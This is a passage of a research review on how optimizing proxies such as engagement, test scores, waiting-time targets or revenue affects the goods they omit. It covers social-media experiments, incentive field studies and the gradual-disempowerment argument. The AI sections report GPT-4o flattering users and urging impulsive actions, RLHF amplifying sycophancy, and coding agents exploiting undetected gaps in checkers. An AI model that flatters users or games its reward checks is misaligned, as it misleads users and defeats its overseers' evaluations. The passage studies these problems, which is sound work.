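Other experiments asked people to leave a platform entirely. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate for $25 a week. The researchers paid a random 27% to stay off for the six weeks before the 2020 American election and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for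 Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, though the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a review the paper cites improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

App records show that people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares these platforms with other apps and provides little evidence about spending less time on a phone. Deactivation also removes wanted use along with unwanted use, so it tests whether people feel better without the platform, not whether the last hour of engagement was worth having. The payments for reduced use come closer to testing the value of that last hour. They raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations,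 mostly through better concentration, with no significant change in happiness or anxiety.

### From choosing content to producing it

A platform that ranks posts can only select from what people have already made. Kleinberg and colleagues show that randomly mixing several kinds of content produces the weighted average of their values of *p*, *q* and *v*. If the most compulsive kind has a moreishness of 0.6, no mixture can exceed 0.6. Creators can raise that limit by inventing a more compulsive format, or extend the range more usefully by finding a better way to explain science.

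There is less direct evidence about how creators adapt to ranking than about ranking itself. Milli and colleagues mention this adaptation only as a limitation of their audit. If users had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewards them, the recent tweets used for comparison would be angrier too, and the audit would understate the ranking's full effect. Experiments that change the ranking for only some users miss this adaptation for a similar reason, since everyone still sees posts by people who write for the usual ranking.

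With chatbots, the system that learns from users' reactions also writes the content, so it can fit its praise to each user. In one well-documented case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

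The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

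OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is strong evidence that user approval can rise while a developer's wider goals suffer. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

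*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines the mechanism through ratings by hired labelers, which differ from feedback from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. It studies training that multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*β* × reward), where a larger *β* means stronger optimization. The paper proves that weak optimization increases agreement with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than corrections. Under strong optimization, rare answers with very high rewards can reverse this outcome.

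Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false belief. Corrections always earn 1 point, while agreeing answers usually earn nothing, but one in 100 is charming enough to earn 5. With light training, at *β* = 0.5, the share of agreeing answers drops to 40%. It rises to 48% at *β* = 1 and 97% at *β* = 2. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that the reward discourages flattery. In Shapira and colleagues' own experiments, differences in reward between agreement and correction were common, and they shifted behaviour in every configuration.

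Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give a reason not to attribute all sycophancy to human approval. They tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Three tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, repeats the user's opinions, and flatters people who ask for personal advice. Before any training on human preferences, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the opinion test, one model rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training and then to 93.5% after a further stage that rewards checkable answers.

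These results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory of when optimization amplifies a tendency the model already has. They also suggest that removing user ratings from training would leave much of the flattery in place. But the three models were small and did not learn from live ratings, so the results cannot show how much such ratings contributed to the GPT-4o episode.

### Surveys and retention as added measures

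Many platforms ask users how satisfied they are, but the answers are far scarcer than behavioural data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using these answers to learn when engagement is a good guide, instead of optimizing the answers directly. One way is to check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, but this can mislead because very long sessions occur mostly when the viewer wants a lot of videos. With the more compulsive videos in the table, a session of 14 videos has an average net value of about zero, while a session of 40 has a value of 8.5. The longest sessions would look the most satisfying even though compulsion had removed four fifths of the viewer's average gain. It is safer to compare satisfaction between users who receive a change and users who do not.

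Platforms can also survey people about how much time they had wanted to spend. The viewer in the example wanted to watch 10 videos and watched 14. A platform should not simply minimize this difference, since the difference would be zero if everyone left. Platforms can also test for impulsive use by suggesting breaks. Someone who still wants to watch will continue after a break, so if many people leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there.

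A satisfaction score protects users best when the tricks that raise engagement do not also raise satisfaction scores. In the classroom model, a second mark kept students studying only while each kind of cheating raised only one of the marks. Clickbait probably scores poorly on satisfaction surveys, because viewers notice that they didn't get what was promised. Flattery can raise both use and ratings. *Position* (2026), a position paper on designing language models for well-being, argues that affirming answers tend to do well in short-term evaluations for this reason. OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later added that it would block releases based on qualitative evidence even when user tests looked good.

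The case for retention is that people eventually leave a service that wastes their time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, retention works best when users have good alternatives. Suppose the time spent on each video would be worth between 0.5 and 1.5 elsewhere, spread evenly across viewers. The platform then makes its videos so compulsive that each visitor watches 15 instead of 10, and half the viewers stop visiting. Viewing per visitor rises by 50%, but total viewing falls by 25%, so a platform that tracked the total would undo the change. If the alternatives are worth only 0.5 to 1, everyone keeps visiting. Total viewing rises by 50%, while the average value to viewers, net of what their time was worth elsewhere, falls from 7.5 to 3.75.

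The model also assumes that users correctly foresee what a visit will be worth. In the 2020 experiment, people underestimated their future use by only about 4%. But when they learned that a payment for using less would begin in three weeks, they cut their use beforehand by at most 12% of the amount expected if they had fully taken their habits into account. Habits also make retention harder to interpret, because a platform can raise it by strengthening habits as well as by serving users better.

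Platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back, so Milli and colleagues predicted that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but they also felt angrier, by 0.27, and more anxious and sad.

How flattery affects engagement with a chatbot depends largely on whether users notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed it, stopped conversing with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. A company would lose some engagement from these users, but they might still count as retained. *Position* describes people with delusional beliefs who took the assistant's supportive language as confirmation, and who would have had little reason to leave. OpenAI began withdrawing its update within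 three days, after watching how people used it and reading their feedback, long before the problem could have shown up in retention figures.

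## Field studies of people paid or judged by a measure

Factories, schools and hospitals often pay or judge people by a single number, and researchers have sometimes also recorded a good that the number leaves out. In some of these studies that good declined or failed to improve, while in others it improved along with the number.

### Faster work and more defects

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output, but inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them. For one round of six to eight hours, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The bonus was worth about 40% of base pay. In another round, the worker received only a letter of encouragement, and the order of the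 two rounds was random. Inspectors hired by the researchers secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it.

Output was 16% higher with the bonus than with the letter, and the defect rate was 72% higher, but output net of defects still rose. The 72% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a regression on logarithms, and the researchers had to add a tiny number to every hourly record since about a quarter of them had no defects. In the plain averages, workers made 1.6% of all possible defects with the bonus, 1.2% with the letter and 0.9% before either.

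The trade-off appeared only among workers who normally earned an hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a piece rate (pay per unit) produced about 4% more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that they were already close to their limit. These workers' results don't show that speed and quality were coupled for them, because in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with competing tasks, which the researchers use, a piece rate leads workers to give up some quality even before a bonus is added.

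The letter alone raised output by about 9%. The defect rate did not rise in the main estimates, which suggests that workers had spare effort to give and, without a bonus, no reason to take it from quality. In the plain averages, however, defects rose somewhat in that round too.

Publishing a measure can have a similar effect to paying for it. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* describes how, in 2002, the American agency that runs Medicare began publishing some of the quality measures its inspectors recorded for nursing homes. The homes improved on the published measures but became significantly worse on the unpublished ones. The data were not enough to tell whether residents were worse off overall.

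### Rewarded and unrewarded tests

Schools allow a closer comparison, because pupils can take a second test that earns their teachers nothing. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) covers 100 schools in western Kenya. In 50 of them, chosen at random, a Dutch charity offered teachers prizes worth 21 to 43% of a month's pay. The prizes went to teachers at schools with high or much-improved results on district exams. By the second year, these 50 schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the other 50 on the formula that decided the prizes.

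About two thirds of that gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. The charity didn't want teachers to push out weak pupils, so its formula gave absent pupils a low score, about 13 out of 100 on average across the subjects. Pupils who sat the exam averaged 38, so each additional pupil who turned up was worth about 25 marks. Participation rose by 7 percentage points. Teachers would have had to raise the average mark by about 3 points to gain as much through better answers. The dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, did not change.

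Scores on the rewarded exams rose by about 0.14 standard deviations. On separate exams not linked to the prizes, the second-year effect was close to zero, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the two effects differed. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, and pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-answer questions. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, although three quarters of them said they had set more. The gain in the score used to award the prizes disappeared once the prizes ended. Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that anything got worse, so the proxy mostly rose while the unmeasured good stayed level.

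From the 1996–97 school year, Chicago pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up, and teachers in the weakest schools could lose their posts. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared the results with the district's earlier trend and with other Midwestern cities. By 2000, scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.2 higher in reading. Scores on a state test without such consequences showed no comparable jump. The journal version, *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005), reports this last finding only for younger pupils.

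In mathematics, pupils improved by 3.9 percentage points on questions about computation and basic number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasizes, but by only 1.7 points on questions about estimation, data and word problems. In reading, they improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions and 3.6 points on the first fifth, so part of the gain probably came from pupils concentrating for longer during the test. Scores also rose in science and social studies, which carried no consequences, but they rose two to four times as much in mathematics and reading. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, which could keep their scores out of the official results.

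In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators, using suspicious patterns of answers and unexpected swings in scores. They estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Cheating increased after the new policy, but the increase explains at most a very small part of the rise in scores.

### What a second test can establish

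Comparing a rewarded test with an unrewarded one serves the same purpose as checking a coding agent's work on held-out tests, but the comparison can mislead. In Chicago, scores on the rewarded Iowa test and the unrewarded state test rose by similar amounts over the 1990s, which might suggest that pupils had learned more in general. But state scores had been rising before the policy began, and only the Iowa scores jumped relative to earlier trends, which might suggest that the gains didn't reflect broader learning. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob says he thinks the data don't necessarily support either conclusion.

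The two tests are not fully comparable because they covered somewhat different material. The state test put more weight on problem-solving, so pupils who had improved at arithmetic would gain less on it even without coaching. Pupils may also have stopped trying on the state test once it no longer mattered, which would open a gap even if they had learned everything their Iowa scores implied. The Kenyan comparison has a similar weakness, because the charity changed its own exams from multiple-choice to mostly written answers in the second year.

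A gain that appears on only one test may still be worth having. The testing expert Daniel Koretz has argued that higher scores matter only if pupils have mastered more of the subject that the test samples. Jacob objects that learning to add fractions is valuable even if the gain does not carry over to other tests. Researchers have to specify which good the test omits before they can say whether it has been lost, and "mathematics" covers more than "computation".

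### From better teaching to cheating

Koretz's book *Measuring Up* describes seven ways teachers respond to a high-stakes test. Three of these raise scores by increasing what pupils know: spending more time on teaching, working harder, and teaching more effectively.

Reallocation means moving teaching time towards what the test covers, and alignment means matching the curriculum to the test. Their effect depends on what teachers cut to make room. Pupils may be better off if a teacher drops material that hardly matters, but if the teacher drops estimation because it earns few marks, the score rises while pupils' overall grasp of mathematics may not. Chicago's large gains in computation look like the result of reallocation, alignment or both.

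Coaching focuses on incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions. The Kenyan teachers who told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank were coaching. Cheating raises scores without adding to what pupils learn, and coaching comes close to that, though some familiarity with the format can help pupils show what they know.

The same reward can produce all seven. Which ones it encourages depends on how much an hour of each adds to the score, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example.

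### Bonuses that also helped other subjects

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) found that paying teachers for gains in two subjects also raised scores in two others. The study covered 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. In 200 of them, chosen at random, teachers could earn a bonus if their pupils improved in mathematics and in Telugu, the local language. The bonus depended on each teacher's own pupils in half of these schools and on the whole school in the other half. It averaged about 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the other 100 by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, which earned teachers no bonus.

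Muralidharan and Sundararaman also examined how the unrewarded subjects improved. They calculated how far each pupil's mathematics and language scores exceeded what earlier results predicted. After accounting for this, they found that being in a bonus school made almost no further difference to science or social studies scores, so teachers probably did nothing special for those subjects. Better mathematics and especially language skills seem to have carried over, as one would expect from joint production. Some of the gain in the unrewarded subjects may simply reflect pupils' ability to read the questions.

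Coaching does not explain the results well. The gains on new questions were similar to those on questions from earlier tests, and the gains on unfamiliar questions were similar to those on textbook-style questions that tested the same ideas. In five of six comparisons, the gains on multiple-choice questions were also similar to those on other types of question.

The researchers use a small model to explain why bonuses might work in such schools. A teacher spends *t*₁ hours on good teaching and *t*₂ on drilling for the test. Learning rises by *f*₁*t*₁ + *f*₂*t*₂ and scores by *g*₁*t*₁ + *g*₂*t*₂. If an hour of drilling raises scores more than an hour of good teaching but adds less to learning, a bonus shifts time towards drilling. The loss of learning is small when *f*₁ and *f*₂ are close, and the gain from teachers working extra hours may outweigh it.

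Suppose an hour of good teaching adds 1 unit of learning and an hour of drilling adds 0.8. A teacher who replaces 10 hours of good teaching with 15 hours of drilling raises learning from 10 to 12 units. If an hour of drilling adds only 0.2 units, the same change reduces learning to 3 units.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman think that both conditions for success may hold in India. A national survey found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching, so there was room for more effort. Exams are also so central to Indian schooling that preparing for them may not differ much from good teaching. The researchers did not measure *f*₁ or *f*₂, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Low initial effort cannot be enough on its own to produce the wider gains, because Kenyan teachers were absent about 20% of the time and their pupils did not show the same gains.

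### England's four-hour target

England required its hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The target measured waiting time but not patients' health. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, the economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated the target's effect from the unusually large number of patients who left the emergency department just before the limit. This natural experiment is less direct than the school trials because the target applied to every hospital, so the researchers had to infer what waiting times would have been without it.

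They estimate that affected patients waited 19 minutes less and that their mortality fell by 14%. Doctors also carried out more treatment in the emergency department and admitted more patients to hospital, which cost money. Some of those admissions may have been made mainly to end the measured wait. But comparisons between patients of different severity and between more and less crowded hospitals suggest that shorter waits, rather than the additional admissions, saved lives. If so, treating people sooner was a shared activity, because it improved both waiting times and patients' chances of survival.

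Hospitals and ambulance services gamed English health targets. Bevan and Hood's *What's measured is what matters* describes patients who had to wait in ambulances outside emergency departments until the hospital was confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. Some ambulance services altered their recorded response times to meet an eight-minute target. At an eye hospital in Bristol, staff cancelled follow-up appointments to meet a target for new patients, and some of the patients whose care they delayed lost their sight.

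The two sets of findings are compatible. Outcomes for emergency patients can improve on average even if some hospitals game the measure, and that average would not include harm to people elsewhere, such as someone waiting for an ambulance that was stuck in a queue. A shorter wait in an emergency department can also be good for the patient in itself. The clearest contrast is the eye hospital, where seeing new patients used appointments that follow-up patients needed, so the two goods competed.

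### What might separate the cases

The Kenyan and Indian programmes are the easiest to compare because both rewarded primary-school teachers for test results and both used random assignment.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Prizes worth 21–43% of a month's pay, in 24 of the 50 schools | Bonuses averaging about 36% of a month's pay |
| Basis of the reward | School's average score or improvement | Improvement of the school or of the teacher's own pupils |
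| Pupils who missed the test | Scored 15 out of 100, or 0 in English | Counted as no improvement, later as a 5-point fall |
| Supervision | Monitors, often teachers from other schools | Outside teams, with central marking |
| Rewarded subjects, second year | +0.14 standard deviations | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
| Unrewarded tests, second year | About zero | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |

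A promising explanation for the different results is that gaming the measure was easier and more rewarding in Kenya. Kenyan teachers could gain a lot on the formula by persuading pupils to sit the exam. Indian teachers gained much less from attendance alone, and outside teams made cheating difficult. But neither experiment varied these rules while keeping everything else the same. Glewwe and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the results differ because of the countries, the ways of measuring learning or the designs of the programmes. The unrewarded tests also differed. The Kenyan tests covered English and mathematics, which the prizes also rewarded, while the Indian tests covered other subjects.

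There is somewhat more evidence about auditing. Two of the factory researchers had earlier run an experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no sign that workers sacrificed quality for speed. Hong and colleagues also cite an experiment that paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, did not get worse. Their reports to the authors, who did not know their identities, became slightly shorter. These comparisons fit the idea that people protect unrewarded work when someone can trace it to them, but none of the studies assigned visibility at random.

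Employers can also hold workers responsible for poor quality. When the American company Safelite began paying installers for each windshield they fitted, productivity rose by more than 40% within a year, but quality fell. It then required installers to repair faulty work before they took new jobs. Other firms have added measures. A law firm that had paid its partners only for hours billed to clients reduced that payment and added a bonus for training, mentoring and similar work. The partners did more of this work and billed fewer hours. A distributor of heating and plumbing products judged its branches on 16 equally weighted measures. IZA World of Labor reports that sales and costs both rose, and profits increased only in branches with experienced managers. Adding measures can therefore redirect effort, but people have to understand them.

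Higher stakes do not have a consistent effect. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating in Chicago responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In India, however, bonuses based on each teacher's own pupils raised scores in the rewarded subjects by 0.28 standard deviations after two years, compared with 0.15 for bonuses based on the whole school. This randomized comparison shows that a more personal incentive can produce more of the rewarded learning, but not how large incentives could get before coaching or cheating became the main response.

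How these effects would change in a longer programme is mostly conjecture. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew in the second year, after teachers had seen the first prizes awarded. Glewwe and colleagues suggest that a permanent programme might have encouraged teachers to invest in lasting learning, but more time could equally have helped them find better ways to game the formula. In India, the average gain in the rewarded subjects also grew, from 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, and students in the incentive schools continued to outscore comparison students in the unrewarded subjects, but two years is too short to rule out later gaming.

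Professional norms may also matter. A doctor who cares about patients has a reason to meet a waiting-time target by treating them sooner, and a teacher who likes teaching has a reason to avoid constant drilling. None of these studies measured or changed such norms, so they cannot show how much of the difference norms explain.

The clearest evidence comes from two analyses that identify a specific activity that produced the measured and unmeasured goods together. The Indian researchers traced the gains in other subjects to mathematics and language, and the English researchers found signs that shorter waits saved lives. Both analyses are weaker than the randomized estimate of a bonus's total effect, because nobody assigned language skills at random.

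### What carries over to AI systems

Findings about tasks and measures should carry over to AI systems better than findings about people. If a skill is useful for both rewarded and unrewarded work, training it may improve both, whether the learner is a person or an AI system. A second measure also has the same uses and pitfalls for AI systems, since held-out tests can be harder than visible ones, much as Chicago's two tests differed in content. Anyone who designs a reward faces the risk seen in Kenya, where the charity added a formula for absent pupils to prevent one kind of gaming, and exploiting that formula became the easiest way to score.

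Limits on effort apply less well to AI agents. Factory workers get tired, so working faster can make it harder to work carefully. An AI agent doesn't tire in this way, but limited time or computing can still force it to choose between speed and care.

People also fear being caught before it has ever happened to them. A teacher may avoid cheating because of what happened to a colleague, or because of a rule not yet enforced. Coding agents respond to instructions and warnings, as the tests with impossible tasks showed, but their reward in training depends on what the checker detects. An exploit it never detects earns full reward, however severe the stated penalty.

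The largest difference between people and models trained with reinforcement learning may be that people have motives of their own. Teachers and doctors do some unmeasured work without being paid for it, and a bonus worth 3% of a year's salary probably leaves most of their reasons intact. A model's base policy can also favour honest work, but reinforcement learning changes that policy directly and can weaken the tendency.

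Training also gives a model far more chances to learn what is rewarded. Some Kenyan teachers did not fully understand until the ceremony at the end of the first year that absent pupils reduced their chances of a prize. A model in training can receive a reward after every attempt, many thousands of times in a single run.

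## Historical evidence: economic output and human welfare

Governments and companies pursue revenue, output and power, and until now they have needed many healthy, educated and cooperative people to get them. Much of what ordinary people value, such as schools and steady wages, has come partly as a joint product of that pursuit. Here the proxy is whatever an institution pursues for itself, such as tax revenue, the omitted good is human welfare, and the shared activity is human work, including the schooling and health care that make people productive. Some writers now argue that AI labour will become a proxy-only activity for a whole economy, because it can raise output without employing or educating anyone.

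### The argument in four premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system setting out to seize power. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the incentives of states and companies. Its title refers to what happens when AI can do people's work and powerful organisations no longer gain by investing in people.

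The first premise is that institutions depend on human labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need staff. Hardly anyone disputes that this is true today.

The second premise is that this dependence sustains some of what institutions do for people. A state that wants revenue has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated people who can get to work pay more tax. People with scarce skills can also demand things that add little to output, such as the free meals and laundry that Drago and Laine say Silicon Valley companies offered to attract programmers. These perks are part of workers' compensation rather than joint production in the strict sense, which schools that raise tax revenue are. AI that replaces workers would weaken the reason to provide either.

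The third premise is that AI can replace most human labour. Drago and Laine contrast AI with the laptop, which made analysts more productive but was useless to a company without them. A common objection is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may still want human teachers, but the state will no longer have a financial reason to fund the schools.

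A government's financial reason to fund schooling can disappear long before human work becomes worthless. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $400,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $120,000, a gain of $20,000. If competition from AI halves the increase in earnings, the treasury gets back only $60,000. A government that cared only about revenue would then stop paying, even though the schooling would still raise earnings by twice its cost.

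The last premise is that no other force is strong enough to preserve the link between economic output and human welfare. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one system spread to the others, because those with economic power can use it to shape politics and culture. Drago and Laine add that states compete, so a government that taxes its AI companies heavily to support its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't.

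History cannot test the third premise, which is a forecast about technology, but it can test the second.

### Peasants, chariots and iron

Being needed for their labour has not been enough to secure people good lives. Agrarian rulers lived off the work of peasants, yet Drago and Laine, following the historian Ian Morris, describe almost all farming societies as rigidly hierarchical. Industrial states had more use for educated workers, prosperous consumers and scientists with some freedom to think. The second premise is therefore more plausible if it is narrowed to say that people do well when institutions need their skills and initiative, not just their physical labour.

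Drago and Laine also draw on *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by McInnes and co-authors, which argues that states can keep only the social arrangements that let them survive against rivals. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron could arm much of the population. Mass infantry replaced the chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. The example suggests that the number of people a ruler needs, at least in war, affects how widely power and wealth are shared. But so much else changed over those centuries that the example illustrates the premise more than it confirms it.

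### Governments that live on oil

Oil allows a closer test, because a government can earn a great deal from it with few workers and little taxation. Political scientists call a country that depends on such income a rentier state. The "resource curse" is a broad term for the economic and political troubles of resource-rich countries. In the studies most relevant to whether rulers answer to citizens, it means that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democratic.

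Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this claim. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with one another over a few decades, so an unmeasured difference between the countries could have produced the correlation. Haber and Menaldo assembled data from as far back as 1800, used statistical models that remove each country's permanent characteristics, and found no resource curse.

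Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was right about a different period. Before the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from oil produced in poorer countries. Then governments renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry, and the money began to go to the state. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the others became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

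Haber and Menaldo also followed 53 resource-reliant countries and judged that resources had helped or not affected 45 of them, since most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross object that this comparison lacks a control group. Countries without oil also became more democratic, and by a much larger amount.

The change after the 1970s supports the second premise better than a simple correlation would. Many of these countries had produced oil before, but the money had gone to different recipients. We would expect this pattern if rulers answer to citizens partly because they need their taxes. The timing is only approximate, however, because Andersen and Ross get the same result with a break in any year from 1982 to 1990, some time after most of the nationalisations. Their model controls for changes that affected every country alike, but not for changes that mainly affected oil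 producers, such as foreign support for friendly rulers.

Ross (2013) reviews the wider literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. He also links petroleum to violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries under certain conditions. He makes these claims only for petroleum, not for minerals in general.

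All this concerns how accountable rulers are to citizens, not how well citizens live. One common explanation of the curse is that oil lets rulers cut taxes and hand out more benefits, which gives people less reason to rebel. If so, citizens could lose political influence while gaining materially.

### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Scholars disagree about whether oil makes rulers generous or neglectful. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were extremely poor in the 1970s, and both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the wealth, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand over the same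 period.

The two rulers had similar income from resources and so similarly little financial need of their people, which means something else must explain the gap. Eibl and Hertog attribute it to the threat of revolt, which leads some autocrats to provide welfare in order to win support. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but don't expect the threat of revolt to help with AI. A ruler who made concessions under threat can withdraw them later, and Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts easier to detect and defeat.

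Norway is the best-known example of a country that benefited from oil, and van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Botswana as another success. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. This is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions when AI begins to replace labour.

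But the Norwegian state has continued to depend on its citizens throughout. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30% of its revenue, so most of the rest still depends on people's work and spending, and people staff its ministries, army and oil platforms. Norway's record shows that good institutions can share out a large windfall, but not that they would survive if the state had no economic or military use for most of its citizens, because no country has yet been in that position.

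### How far the comparison with oil reaches

Some of oil's harm is unrelated to a ruler's incentives. Van der Ploeg discusses how a resource boom may raise the exchange rate and make a country's other industries less competitive. War is another possible confounder. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals and where nearly three quarters of the population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They quote a World Bank passage that attributes this poverty to a long history of conflict and political upheaval. Untapped minerals also provide no income that could free a government from depending on taxes.

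AI also differs from oil in ways that make the argument stronger. An oil state still needs soldiers and administrators, sells its oil to economies that run on human labour, and has to plan for when the oil runs out. Drago and Laine expect AI eventually to do the soldiers' and administrators' work, to keep improving, and never to run out.

Other differences between oil and AI weaken the comparison. Oil does not make teaching or medicine cheaper, but AI may. If AI tutors cut the cost of schooling in the earlier example from $100,000 to $50,000, the treasury's $60,000 return would cover it again. If services were cheaper, a government would also give up less by providing them without any return.

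The oil studies therefore moderately support the idea that rulers who don't need taxpayers can more easily avoid answering to them. The evidence that welfare falls as a result is much weaker, and we can't use these studies to estimate how large either effect would be with AI.

### Votes, ownership and AI that acts for people

Votes and laws already restrain governments that could profit by ignoring them, and Norway's voters kept their influence after oil revenue arrived. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* gives three reasons why voting may restrain governments less in the future. AI could greatly improve surveillance, make production less dependent on workers, and give a government an army with no one who might refuse an order. Each of these changes would leave elections in place but reduce what a government risks by ignoring the results.

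Ownership is a second possible safeguard. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. Income that had gone to workers would go to shareholders, who could have AI systems invest it. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. The essay concludes that a few people might become extremely powerful, but not that everyone would lose power. To spread ownership, it suggests that a government could give each citizen a share of AI tax revenue, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns.

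Kulveit replied in the comments that property and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so redistribution leaves people more dependent on the state's continued goodwill. He added that formal ownership can outlast real control. His example was HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. It still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it.

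Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, opponents drove out James II, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The case supports Kulveit's point that a title can become empty, but it is poor evidence that owners would fail to notice or resist. The essay's reply on property is also fair but incomplete. Property already depends on the state, but people can now fall back on their wages or withhold their work if the state stops protecting it, and they would lose both options.

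Consumer demand might also keep economic output tied to human welfare, because companies make what people will buy. This depends on people having money to spend, so demand cannot replace wages, ownership or public support. Drago and Laine think that much of the economy could eventually run without human customers, with companies selling energy, machines and computing to one another. Kulveit argues that culture shapes what people want, so if AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, consumer choice may end up reflecting the producers' aims. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions this, arguing that people harmed by such content would visibly do worse and others would copy those who were flourishing.

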